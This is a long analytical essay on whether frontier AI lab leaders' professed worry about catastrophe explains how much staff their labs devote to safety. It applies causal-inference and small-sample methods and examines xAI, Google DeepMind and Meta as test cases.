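The gap between the bounds is 30 points, the full range that a safety share was allowed to cover. The gap is this wide because every lab is missing one of its two outcomes, and that outcome could lie anywhere in the range. For the same reason, the bounds always include zero, and sixty labs with the same averages would give the same bounds as six. More labs would reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but would not supply any of the missing outcomes.

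A researcher needs further assumptions to narrow the bounds. Lowering the maximum safety share to 15% gives bounds of −2.5 and +12.5 points, which still include zero. Assuming instead that worry never makes a safety team smaller raises the lower bound to zero and leaves the upper bound at +20. *Process Tracing with Causal Models* allows for assumptions like this and gives the example of a researcher who believes that ethnic diversity never prevents a civil war. For labs, the assumption is plausible but not certain, because a worried leader might decide that lobbying governments, or reaching the frontier before a reckless competitor, would do more good than hiring another safety researcher. Adopting the assumption also rules out a negative effect without providing evidence against one.

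The 10-point difference equals the average effect only under the much stronger assumption that the two groups' average shares would have been equal if all six leaders had been worried, and also equal if none had. That assumption fails in the example where donors insisted on worried chief executives and in the one where failed start-ups dropped out of the comparison.

### Managers who change companies

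Nobody can observe the same lab under two leaders at once, but it may be possible to follow the same leader from one company to another. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, did this for large American companies. They combined Forbes data on the chief executives of the 800 largest firms from 1969 to 1999 with a database of the five highest-paid executives at 1,500 listed firms from 1992 to 1999. They found slightly more than 500 executives, at about 600 firms, who had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. Only 117 of these executives had moved from one chief executive job to another.

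For each policy, such as spending on research and development, they estimated an equation of this form:

Firm's policy in a given year = year effect + firm effect + effects of the firm's current circumstances + manager effects + error

The firm effect accounts for whatever stays the same about a company throughout the period. A manager effect measures how far policies at both of a manager's firms departed from what the rest of the equation predicted while that manager was there. Bertrand and Schoar then checked how much adding manager effects improved the equation's fit.

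Adding managers to the equation raised the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average. For the number of acquisitions, the share rose from 25% to 36%. For research spending, probably the closest of the measures to safety staffing, it rose from 78% to 83%. But adding chief executives alone raised it only to 79%, and the rest of the gain came from finance chiefs and other executives, many of them heads of divisions. If AI labs are at all similar, a comparison of chief executives alone could overlook the people whose views matter most for the safety budget.

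Bertrand and Schoar also tested whether managers carried their habits from one firm to the next. Each point of research spending above the equation's prediction at a manager's first firm was associated with about 0.65 points above the prediction at the second. When they repeated the calculation as if each manager had joined the second firm three years earlier than they did, the figure fell to 0.09. So the second firm's spending mostly changed after the manager arrived, which counts against the idea that the firm was already moving in that direction.

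When a firm changes its policies after a new manager arrives, the board may have already decided on the change and waited for the manager to carry it out. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged this possibility and said that, because firms do not choose their executives at random, they were not trying to estimate the causal effect of managers. An AI lab's board might likewise hire a worried chief executive because it already wanted a larger safety team.

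Later work also casts doubt on the more modest claim. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate the study and found generally weaker manager effects. They then randomly shuffled managers' periods of employment, which should have removed any real link between a manager and a firm's policies. The shuffled data generally gave results as strong as those from the real data. With hundreds of managers to fit, the equation seems to produce a "style" even when no such link exists.

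Even if the method is reliable, frontier labs provide too little data for it. Bertrand and Schoar point out that they cannot separate the effect of a manager who never changes companies from the effect of the firm, because the two are always present together. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding, so any constant effect of his beliefs cannot be separated from the effects of anything else that has always been true of the company. He previously worked at OpenAI, and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI before starting xAI, but neither was OpenAI's chief executive. Even if a researcher counted both as moves, two people would be too few to distinguish a habit from a coincidence.

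### Sudden changes of leader

A chief executive's death or illness is in some ways better evidence than a planned change of job, because the board did not time it to change the company's direction. In *Managers Who Lack Style*, Small (2011) posted a summary by the finance researchers Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce, who looked for such events among 8,615 American firms between 1990 and 2007. They counted deaths and health problems, and in some analyses ordinary retirements. They found no significant evidence of abnormal changes afterwards in growth in assets, investment, debt or profitability, which they called quite surprising.

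The published version, *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013), compares these sudden departures with those that were probably connected to the firm's own situation, such as a dismissal by the board. If leaders had strong personal styles, a firm's policies should swing unusually far in one direction or the other whenever a new leader took over. Fee and colleagues found unusually large swings only after the second kind of departure, especially where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. They interpret this to mean that new leaders can change a firm's policies, in ways that the board anticipates when it appoints them. According to the abstract, managers also do not seem to take their styles from one employer to the next, and the standard statistical tests for style are inappropriate. The last point agrees with the result of the shuffled data.

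This suggests that comparing an AI lab before and after a planned change of leader would probably overstate the effect of the leader's beliefs. If a board appoints an unworried chief executive and the safety team then shrinks, the board may have wanted both. A sudden change would be more informative, though the finding of no effect is hard to apply to AI labs. None of the policies in the 2011 summary concerned staff composition, and a founder may have more influence over a young lab than a typical chief executive has over a large listed company.

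The number of cases is again the main difficulty. Safety teams grow and shrink for many reasons, so a researcher would need to know how much they usually vary before calling any one change abnormal. Very few chief executives of six labs will die or fall seriously ill, and perhaps none will before the industry has changed beyond recognition. OpenAI's board abruptly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but that was a deliberate decision rather than a chance event, and he was back within days.

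### A comparison lab built from other labs

Abadie describes a method that needs only one change, provided there are enough unaffected cases to compare it with. Synthetic control builds a substitute for the missing counterfactual from a weighted average of other cases. The researcher chooses the weights so that the average closely matches the affected case before the change. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The estimated effect at a later time *t* is then:

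Effect at time *t* = outcome of the affected case at *t* − weighted average of the other cases' outcomes at *t*

His main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on the income of the former West Germany. The method built a synthetic West Germany from a pool of 16 other industrialised countries, with weights of 42% for Austria, 22% for the United States, 16% for Japan, 11% for Switzerland, 9% for the Netherlands and zero for the rest. From 1981 to 1990 West Germany's output per person averaged about $15,809, and the synthetic version's about $15,802. The simple average of the 16 countries was much further off, at $13,669, and so was Austria alone, at $14,817. The synthetic version also followed West Germany closely from 1960 until reunification. After 1990 the two diverged, with the real West Germany below the synthetic one.

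In a hypothetical version for AI labs, a lab with a safety share of 6% replaces its worried leader with an unworried one. Two other labs, with shares of 4% and 10%, keep their leaders. Weighting the 4% lab by two thirds and the 10% lab by one third gives an average of 6%, which matches the lab that changed leaders. A year later, the two comparison labs have shares of 5% and 11%, so their weighted average is 7%. If the lab with the new leader has fallen to 3%, the estimated effect of the change is −4 percentage points.

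A match in one year could easily be a coincidence, however, so the method needs a long record from before the change. West Germany had three decades of comparable statistics, but no frontier lab has published even a few years of comparable safety shares. Abadie also recommends pretending that the change happened earlier, to check whether a gap appears before the real date. When he moved reunification back to 1980, the two lines stayed together for another ten years and separated at around the real date. A lab with only three years of records would have too few for this test.

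The affected case must also lie within or close to the range of the others. If one lab has a safety share of 12% and no other lab exceeds 6%, no weighted average of the others can reach 12%. This is a problem because people most want to explain the labs with unusually large safety teams. Abadie notes that a researcher can sometimes study changes in the outcome instead of its level, but year-to-year changes are noisier, which matters a lot when a team has only a few dozen members.

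Competition for staff causes another problem, because the method assumes that a change at one case does not affect the others, and safety researchers who leave one lab may well join another. In the invented example, the other two labs might each have gained their extra point by hiring people who had left the first. If so, they would have stayed at 4% and 10% without the change of leader, and the average would have remained 6%. The effect of the change would then be −3 points rather than −4. Abadie's remedy is to leave out any case that the change might have affected. With so few labs recruiting from the same pool of researchers, that could mean leaving out every comparison lab.

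Even with a perfect match, six labs are too few for a result to reach the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. To judge whether an effect could be due to chance, Abadie treats each of the other cases as if it had also undergone the change and builds a synthetic version of it. For every case, he measures the gap between the case and its synthetic version, then divides the gap after the change by the gap before it. The *p*-value is the fraction of all cases, including the one that actually changed, with a ratio at least as large as that case's. With six labs, the lowest possible *p*-value is one in six, or about 17%. Reaching 5% would take at least 20 labs.

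All of this requires a lab that changed leaders after a long enough period under the old one. A lab still run by its founder has no earlier period to match, because its whole history took place under the leader whose effect the researcher wants to measure.

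## More possible causes than labs

A researcher without a comparison lab can still try to adjust for the differences between existing labs. This works well with hundreds of companies. With six labs, there are more differences than labs, so the researcher cannot adjust for them all.

A comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral covers only six labs, but at least nine traits could plausibly influence both what a lab's leader believes or says about catastrophe and how much of its staff works on safety.

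| Trait | Possible influence on the leader | Possible influence on safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' network | Worried friends help to found the lab and choose who runs it | The same friends become the first safety hires |
| Early funders | Donors insist on a worried chief executive | Donors ask for safety work |
| Founding date | People who found a lab when extinction risk is in the news may worry about it more | A young lab may not yet have hired beyond its core engineers |
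| Legal form | A charitable or public-benefit purpose appeals to worried leaders | Directors can more easily defend spending that earns nothing |
| Parent company | The parent picks an executive who suits its main business | The parent's own security and legal staff do some of the work |
| Revenue model | Business customers may like a cautious leader | A mass-market chatbot needs staff to deal with abuse |
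| Size | Leaders of large companies clear their statements with lawyers | Sales and support staff dilute the safety share |
| Regulation | Laws oblige leaders to discuss risks | Laws oblige labs to test and report |
| Incidents | A serious failure frightens the leader | A serious failure prompts hiring |

A sceptic could reject several of the nine traits. The link between a lab's age and its leader's fears is fairly speculative, and an incident after a leader takes office may result from that leader's own decisions. The evidence for regulation is stronger. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A lab needs staff to write these frameworks and to run the tests it commits to in them. Even if only six of the nine traits remained, there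 would be as many confounders as labs.

### Six equations

To estimate the effect of belief while holding other traits constant, a researcher would usually fit an equation of this form:

Safety share = a + b × worry + c1 × trait 1 + c2 × trait 2 + … + error

Here *a* is a baseline, and *b* is how many percentage points the safety share rises with each extra unit of the leader's worry. Each additional trait has its own coefficient. Each lab supplies one equation because it has one safety share and one set of traits.

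King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Determining What to Observe*, a chapter of their textbook *Designing Social Inquiry*, show what happens when there are too few equations. They take a single observation and two unknown effects:

35 = 3 × b1 + 5 × b2

The values 10 and 1 solve this equation, but so do 5 and 4, and so do −10 and 13. In the last solution, the first cause lowers the outcome instead of raising it. The same problem arises with six labs and nine confounders. Counting the baseline and the effect of the leader's worry, there are six equations and 11 unknowns, so infinitely many solutions fit the data. Worry enlarges the safety team in some of them and shrinks it in others.

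With exactly six unknowns there is a single solution, but it is no more informative. A baseline and any five traits will fit six labs exactly, even if the traits are irrelevant, provided that none of them can be worked out from the others. For example, the names of the six labs, in the order given above, have 6, 9, 14, 4, 3 and 7 letters. The five traits could be the number of letters and its square, cube, fourth power and fifth power. Because no two names have the same length, some set of coefficients reproduces the labs' safety shares exactly, whatever the shares are.

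Suppose, for illustration, that the shares are 6% at OpenAI, 12% at Anthropic, 5% at Google DeepMind, 2% at Meta, and 1% each at xAI and Mistral. The equation based on letters fits all six exactly, but it also predicts a safety share of about 124% for Alibaba Cloud, whose name has 12 letters. Five sensible traits, such as legal form and revenue model, would also fit the six labs exactly, for the same reason, so the fit would not be evidence that they were the right traits.

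### The cost of each control

The degrees of freedom are the number of independent observations minus the number of quantities a researcher estimates from them. With six labs, estimating the baseline and the effect of worry leaves four. The researcher needs these four to judge how far labs typically fall from the equation's predictions, and therefore how large an effect chance alone might produce.

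The usual test computes *t*, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance. By convention, an effect is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a *t* at least that far from zero no more than 5% of the time. With fewer degrees of freedom, *t* must be farther from zero for the effect to be significant.

| Traits in the equation | Degrees of freedom | Threshold for *t* | Correlation needed |
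|---|---|---|---|
| Worry alone | 4 | 2.78 | 0.81 |
| Worry and one control | 3 | 3.18 | 0.88 |
| Worry and two controls | 2 | 4.30 | 0.95 |
| Worry and three controls | 1 | 12.71 | 0.997 |
| Worry and four controls | 0 | No test possible | No test possible |

The last column gives the correlation needed between worry and safety share after allowing for the controls, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. With three controls, it has to be almost perfect.

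Suppose the estimated effect of worry is 10 percentage points. With worry alone in the equation, the effect is significant if its standard error is below 3.6 points. That limit falls to 2.3 points with two controls and 0.8 with three. A good control can lower the standard error by explaining some of the scatter between labs, but the third control would have to cut it by about two thirds to make up for the lower limit. Outside counts of OpenAI's safety staff differ by a factor of 13, so errors in the data alone could easily exceed these limits.

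Collier makes the same point about countries in *The Comparative Method*: as the number of explanations approaches the number of cases, statistical comparison rapidly becomes less useful for choosing between the explanations. King, Keohane and Verba add that researchers often respond to an unclear result by considering more possible causes, which makes the result even less clear. But leaving out a confounder biases the estimate. With six labs, a researcher can either ignore most of the confounders or accept an estimate too imprecise to use.

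### Chance and confounding

Suppose a researcher leaves out all the controls and finds a correlation of 0.8 between worry and safety share. Most social scientists would consider that strong, but it falls just short of the 0.81 needed with six labs. To find an approximate 95% interval, the researcher first converts the correlation to a scale on which errors are more evenly spread:

z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.8) / (1 − 0.8)) = 1.10

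Standard error of z = 1 / √(6 − 3) = 0.58

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives values of *z* from −0.03 to 2.23, which convert back to correlations from −0.03 to 0.98. The data from the six labs are therefore compatible with both no relationship and a nearly perfect one. Even if the true correlation were 0.6, a sample of six labs would give a significant result only about one time in five.

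A single lab can produce the whole correlation. Suppose five leaders have worry scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their labs have safety shares of 3%, 2%, 5%, 2% and 3%. The correlation is zero. If a sixth lab has a worry score of 10 and a safety share of 12%, the correlation across all six rises to 0.86, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. The result depends entirely on the sixth lab, and anything else unusual about that lab would explain it equally well.

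One lab can also wrongly seem to disprove a hypothesis. Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, warned against rejecting a hypothesis because of one contrary case, a mistake that is tempting when there are fewer than ten cases. xAI has a small safety team and a leader who has called for a slowdown. This refutes the claim that worried leaders always build large safety teams, but it is only modest evidence against the claim that they tend to.

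Exact worry scores are hard to defend, so a researcher might rank the labs instead. Six labs can be ranked in 720 orders, so if worry had nothing to do with safety share, the two rankings would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching perfectly. A perfect match would be strong evidence against coincidence, but leaders' public statements are probably too similar to support a full ranking. The researcher may only be able to separate the three more worried leaders from the three less worried ones, and there are just 20 ways to choose the first group. The chance that the more worried leaders would run the three labs with the highest safety shares by coincidence is then 1 in 20, or 1 in 10 if the researcher would have found the reverse pattern equally striking.

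Searching through many traits makes such accidents likely. Suppose the nine traits in the first table were all irrelevant and unrelated to one another, and each split the six labs into two groups of three. Each trait would have a 1 in 10 chance of perfectly separating the labs with high safety shares from those with low ones, in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one trait would do so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

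If the labs' rankings by leaders' worry and by safety team size were unrelated, the probability of a perfect match would be 1 in 720. A match would be certain if worry alone determined team size, but also if donors determined both. A perfect match is therefore strong evidence against chance, but it doesn't help determine whether leaders' beliefs or donors' choices explain the staffing.

### When the labs are nearly the whole population

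A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if only chance were at work. In an opinion poll, the chance comes from choosing the respondents, since a different sample would have given a slightly different answer. The six labs are most of the frontier labs that exist, not a sample drawn from a larger pool. Sampling error disappears when a sample includes everyone, so the only error in the difference in average safety share between labs with worried leaders and the others would come from mistakes in counting.

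A *p*-value can still be meaningful if we treat the six labs as one result of a process that might have turned out differently. For example, founders might have met other investors, or a failed start-up might have survived. The *p*-value then depends on a model of that process, and six labs are too few to check the model. The calculation based on rankings instead compares the real labs with an imaginary lottery that assigns leaders at random. Since boards and founders choose leaders for reasons, a result that would be surprising in a lottery may be ordinary in practice.

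Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, argue that the usual worries about a biased sample do not arise when researchers study every case they want to explain. This is fair if the question concerns only the labs that exist. But a complete list of those labs leaves out failed start-ups, and it doesn't show the share of staff each lab would have had working on safety under a different leader.

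### The degrees-of-freedom debate

Political scientists argued over this problem long before there were frontier labs, because they often compare a few countries that differ in many ways. Applied to labs, the case against such comparisons has five premises:

1. A comparison has to estimate one quantity for each possible cause, plus a baseline.
2. The data can settle those quantities only if there are at least as many independent observations as quantities, and can test them only if there are more.
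3. Each lab supplies one observation.
4. There are about six labs and, counting the leader's belief, about ten possible causes.
5. Dropping a cause from the list biases the estimate if that cause is a confounder.

If all five are true, comparing the labs cannot show how much their leaders' beliefs matter.

Lijphart described the difficulty as "many variables, small number of cases". He advised researchers to use statistics on a large sample whenever they could, and suggested ways to reduce the problem when they couldn't. One was to merge causes that reflect much the same underlying characteristic. A researcher might combine early funders, legal form and revenue model into a single measure of commercial pressure. That would save two degrees of freedom, but the merged measure would be a poor control if, say, funders affect safety staffing far more than legal form does.

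Lijphart also recommended comparing cases that resemble each other in most respects but differ in the suspected cause. Traits the cases share can't explain a difference in outcome, so researchers don't need to control for them. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought it unworkable in politics because no two societies are similar enough. Lijphart considered Mill's standard too strict. Among frontier labs, the closest match is probably OpenAI and Anthropic, two independent start-ups. But the leaders of both warn of catastrophe, so there is little difference in professed belief to study.

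The sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued in 1991 that Mill's methods work with a few cases only under severe assumptions. A cause must always produce its effect, there must be only one cause, causes must not interact, and there must be no measurement errors. Suppose the first assumption fails, and a leader's worry only raises a lab's chance of having a large safety team from 30% to 70%. If a researcher compares one lab whose leader is worried with one whose leader isn't, the chance that only the first has a large team is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. There is a 9% chance of the opposite result and a 42% chance that the labs do not differ. Even this strong tendency would therefore show up in fewer than half of such pairs.

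In 1975 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that one case can supply more than one observation, because a theory about a single case usually predicts many things about it and a researcher can check each of them. *Building in Degrees of Freedom Analysis in Case Study Research* (2016) credits him with the method and describes its use in marketing research to compare four theories of how groups in organisations make decisions.

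Suppose the funder-selection theory makes eight predictions about one lab's history, each with an even chance of coming true if the theory is false. If the predictions are independent, the probability that at least seven come true by luck is 9 in 256, or 3.5%. But if a single grant agreement accounts for five of them, the researcher has closer to four pieces of evidence than eight.

King, Keohane and Verba give the example of a researcher who has three case studies of countries jointly building a weapons system, and seven plausible reasons why such projects succeed. More detailed descriptions of the three projects would not show which reasons were correct. They recommend that the researcher instead treat every major decision within a project as an observation, as long as the theory implies something about those decisions. At a lab, these might be decisions to approve or refuse a new safety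 post. Such decisions could show how the lab allocates staff, but even a hundred of them made under the same chief executive and funders would cover only one combination of the two.

Mahoney and Terrie reject the first premise. They argue that researchers who compare a few cases want to know whether a cause had an effect in those particular cases, not what its average effect is, and that a single observation can rule out an explanation. These researchers choose between the remaining explanations by process tracing, the close study of events inside each case. In the earlier *Strategies of Causal Inference in Small-N Analysis* (2000), Mahoney distinguished this within-case work from sorting cases into categories and from ranking them. He linked scholars' sharply different conclusions about small comparisons to the use of all three.

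Some claims also need fewer cases than others. Mahoney and Terrie cite a calculation by Dion that five cases may be enough for 95% confidence that a cause is necessary, meaning that the outcome never happens without it. In a simple version, suppose we think it equally likely that a worried leader is necessary for a large safety team and that leaders are irrelevant. Suppose also that if leaders are irrelevant, half of the labs with large teams would have worried leaders. If five labs with large teams all have worried leaders, the odds that a worried leader is necessary become 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

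There are not five such cases among the frontier labs, because at most two or three of the six seem to have large safety teams. The calculation also covers only two possibilities and leaves out confounders, such as funding, that could result in every lab with a large team having a worried leader.

Mahoney and Terrie's reply is persuasive for questions about particular labs, but less so for the claim that leaders' beliefs determine safety staffing, which is about labs in general. Someone who accepts the reply has to give up the general claim, at least for now, and ask instead whether one leader's fear produced the safety team at one lab. The evidence for that would come mainly from that lab's history.

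### Adding more labs

Lijphart's first suggestion was to find more cases. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers the six labs discussed here and three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. With nine labs and worry as the only explanatory variable, seven degrees of freedom remain and the threshold for *t* falls from 2.78 to 2.36. The approximate interval for a correlation of 0.8 narrows to between 0.29 and 0.96, so chance would no longer be a good explanation for such a correlation.

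The larger group of nine labs helps much less with confounding, because there are still more unknowns (eleven) than labs. To test the effect of worry while controlling for all nine confounders, a researcher would need at least 12 labs, and with 12 the threshold for *t* would again be 12.71. With 21 labs it would fall to 2.23. There may not be 21 companies that train models near the frontier, and including companies with weaker models would change the question.

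The Chinese companies also introduce a new difference, since their ratings, according to the institute, largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership. Controlling for country would use up one of the three degrees of freedom gained, and the three companies could then provide evidence about belief only through differences among themselves. Mahoney and Terrie warn more generally that even a modest increase in the number of cases can introduce causes that did not matter before.

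Labs that answer to the same regulator are not fully independent observations either. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Societies may share a custom because they copied it from one another or inherited it from a common source, so counting each one separately can exaggerate the evidence. Lijphart notes that statistical controls do not solve this problem. The original six labs have it too, since people from OpenAI founded both Anthropic and xAI.

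### Counting lab-years

Researchers can also get more observations by counting each lab once a year. Six labs over five years give 30 lab-years. If these were independent, the approximate interval for a correlation of 0.8 would run from 0.62 to 0.90, and a correlation of only 0.36 would be statistically significant.

But a lab's safety share this year is usually close to its share last year, so the second figure adds little to the first. Suppose the correlation between any two years at the same lab is 0.9, and each leader's level of worry stays the same throughout. The number of independent observations that the data are worth is then:

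Effective observations = (labs × years) / (1 + (years − 1) × correlation)

= (6 × 5) / (1 + 4 × 0.9) = 30 / 4.6 ≈ 6.5

Four more years of data on every lab add about as much information as half of one additional lab. Collecting data for longer would hardly help, because the effective number of labs can never exceed 6 / 0.9, or about 6.7. Monthly figures would not raise this limit if they were at least as closely correlated.

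The correlation of 0.9 is only an assumption, and at 0.5 the 30 lab-years would be equivalent to 10 independent observations. The formula also assumes that distant years resemble each other as much as neighbouring ones. If years further apart are less alike, a long record contains more information than the formula implies, but frontier labs are too young to have one.

Repeated observations of a lab are more useful if its leader's belief changes, because fixed traits such as founding date and early funders then cannot confound the comparison. Lijphart thought that studying one country over time was generally better than comparing two similar countries, but added that "the same country is not really the same at different times". Frontier labs change faster than most countries. A lab's legal form, revenue model, size and the laws it has to obey could all change in the same year as its leader's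 belief.

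## Lab traits that come in bundles

More labs would help only if they combined these traits in new ways. Suppose every lab with a worried leader also attracted safety-minded recruits and had funders who gave or invested money partly because they wanted AI to be safe. Even with a hundred labs, a comparison could show that this bundle of traits affects safety staffing, but not which of the traits matter.

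Imagine 50 labs that have all three traits and a safety share of 12% each, and 50 that have none of them and a share of 2% each. If we score a trait as 1 when a lab has it and 0 when it doesn't, both of these formulas fit all 100 labs exactly:

Safety share = 2% + 10 points × worried leader

Safety share = 2% + 10 points × mission-minded funders

The leader's worry adds ten points under the belief formula and nothing under the funder formula. A formula in which recruits add all ten points fits equally well, and so does one in which worry adds 30 points and funders subtract 20. A pattern this regular across 100 labs would not arise by chance, so the small-sample problem is gone. But the formulas give different predictions only for combinations of traits that none of the 100 labs has. For example, for a lab with a worried leader and ordinary funders, the belief formula predicts a safety share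 of 12% and the funder formula predicts 2%.

### The cost of overlapping traits

If the traits overlap heavily but not completely, a researcher can estimate separate effects, though not precisely. The variance inflation factor measures how much precision the overlap costs:

Variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the fraction of the variation in leaders' worry that the other traits in the equation predict. The factor is the variance of the estimated effect of worry divided by what that variance would be if worry were unrelated to the other traits. At an R² of 0.9 the factor is 10, so the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 3.2 times as large.

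| R² | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by | Labs needed to match six with unrelated traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.2 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 600 |
| 1 | Infinite | No estimate possible | No number is enough |

The labs that break the pattern provide what little precision remains. Ignoring recruits, suppose that two of the 100 labs are exceptions. One has a worried leader, ordinary funders and a safety share of 9%. The other has an unworried leader, mission-minded funders and a safety share of 5%. The best-fitting equation then attributes 7 percentage points to worry and 3 to funders. The other 98 labs determine only the sum of the two effects, which is 10 points, and the difference between the two exceptions determines how to divide it. If a recount at the first exception lowered its share from 9% to 5%, the split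 would become 5 and 5, even though nothing had changed at the other 99 labs.

### Five traits at six labs

The table applies this to the six labs from the previous comparison. It shows ownership and legal form as of October 2026. A question mark means the evidence conflicts or the answer depends on the date or definition.

| Lab | Leader professes catastrophic risk | Mission-minded early funders | Founders from the safety community | Independent company | Public-benefit form |
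|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | No | No |
| Meta | No? | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes? | No? | No? | No? |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The best source on leaders' beliefs is the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which collects their public statements. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but wrote in 2025 that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics". Google DeepMind has a question mark because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, warns of disaster, while Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, has said that the biggest risk could be missing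 out.

The funding column depends heavily on how one judges Elon Musk's motives. According to ABC News, he was the main funder of OpenAI when it began as a non-profit. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against the company, he testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from AI as the people he was suing. The same doubt applies to xAI, where Musk is both the leader and the main reason to call the early money mission-minded. Jaan Tallinn, who also finances research on extinction risk, led Anthropic's first investment round. He and Musk both invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, but so did ordinary venture capitalists.

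Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on safety at OpenAI. OpenAI and DeepMind each had some founders who worried about advanced AI before the lab existed and others with no record of such worry. Two of xAI's co-founders signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but that is weak evidence that they belonged to a safety community. All 11 co-founders Musk recruited had reportedly left by March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

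Five yes-or-no traits allow 32 combinations, and six labs can fill at most six of them. These six labs fill only five, because OpenAI and Anthropic have the same combination. However the table's ten question marks are resolved, at least 26 combinations remain empty.

The columns for leaders and early funders are identical, so R² between those two traits is 1 and the table can't be used to separate their effects. If we instead classify xAI's early money as ordinary, because venture investors expecting a profit supplied much of it, R² falls to 0.5 and an estimate becomes possible. With the illustrative safety shares from the previous section (6% at OpenAI, 12% at Anthropic, 5% at Google DeepMind, 2% at Meta, and 1% each at xAI and Mistral), funders then add 6.7 percentage points and the leader's worry subtracts 0.5. The second figure is just xAI's 1% minus the 1.5% average of Meta and Mistral.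 Reclassifying one lab's funding is therefore enough to make the data appear to refute belief-driven allocation, which the original table could not test.

### The labs that break the pattern

xAI is the clearest exception to the idea that worried leaders build large safety teams. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10–20% in 2024, and told jurors in 2026 that it "could kill us all". Yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company. Its list of technical safety papers relevant to extreme risks, which runs to the end of May 2026, contains none from xAI.

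The lack of evidence could mean only that xAI is secretive. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the company did not answer the institute's latest survey, and that the institute and several of its reviewers are deeply worried about AI, so they may be hard to satisfy. xAI has also had people responsible for safety. Jimmy Ba led that work until he resigned in February 2026, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, stayed on as an adviser, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026).

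Still, xAI reported only four safety staff in 2025, and some former employees describe even less. One told an interviewer that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk considered safety measures a form of censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Another, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety problems, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports. Their accounts fit the company's own figure, though both have reasons to speak badly of xAI, and their complaints mostly concern offensive output from its chatbot, Grok, which has little to do with extinction.

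xAI therefore refutes the strong claim that professed belief is sufficient for a large safety team, though one exception cannot rule out a tendency. Professed belief might also be sufficient in combination with something xAI lacks, such as founders who had worked on safety before.

Someone could also save the strong claim by restricting it to sincere belief and denying that Musk is sincere. OpenAI's lawyer implied that he isn't, suggesting that his concerns sharpened whenever someone else was in control, according to Axios. Newsday reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told Musk's lawyers that he was creating a company in "the exact same space" despite the risks he cites. But a sincere person might do that if they thought others would build the technology anyway. Musk might also believe that safety depends on something other than safety staff. He testified that people building human-level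 AI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", though xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. If someone inferred his insincerity from the small team, the restricted claim would be impossible to refute.

Google DeepMind is more informative about ownership. The Future of Life Institute's list has 40 of its papers since 2023, against 46 from Anthropic and 28 from OpenAI. Paper counts are a poor measure of staff, but a lab with no serious safety group could hardly have published 40. A company therefore does not have to be independent, or have a public-benefit form, to do substantial safety work. A commercial parent might still keep the safety team smaller. Google DeepMind's annual count fell from 13 papers in 2023 to nine in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from seven to 20. We would expect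 this if Google were restraining safety research, but also if Google DeepMind had become more secretive about research in general.

Whether Google DeepMind fits the belief explanation depends on who decides how many safety researchers to hire. If Hassabis decides, the lab fits, because he is worried about AI risk and the lab does safety work. If Pichai decides, the lab has a substantial safety group under a leader who rarely discusses extreme risks, so belief at the top is not necessary. Both cases are consistent with the weaker claim that somebody senior has to be worried.

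Meta is the better test of whether belief is necessary for safety staffing. The institute described Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as the strongest opponents of existential-risk concerns at any major company. Zuckerberg had called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". In the 2026 survey, Meta nevertheless listed one team for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment, and another for AI security.

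A change of leadership may partly explain these teams. Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer in 2025, had earlier written with Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that superintelligent systems could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons. The institute found that Meta put more emphasis on catastrophic risk after Wang's arrival. In April 2026 the company added loss of control to its safety framework, but it also replaced an instruction to stop development at the most dangerous level with "Develop with Mitigations".

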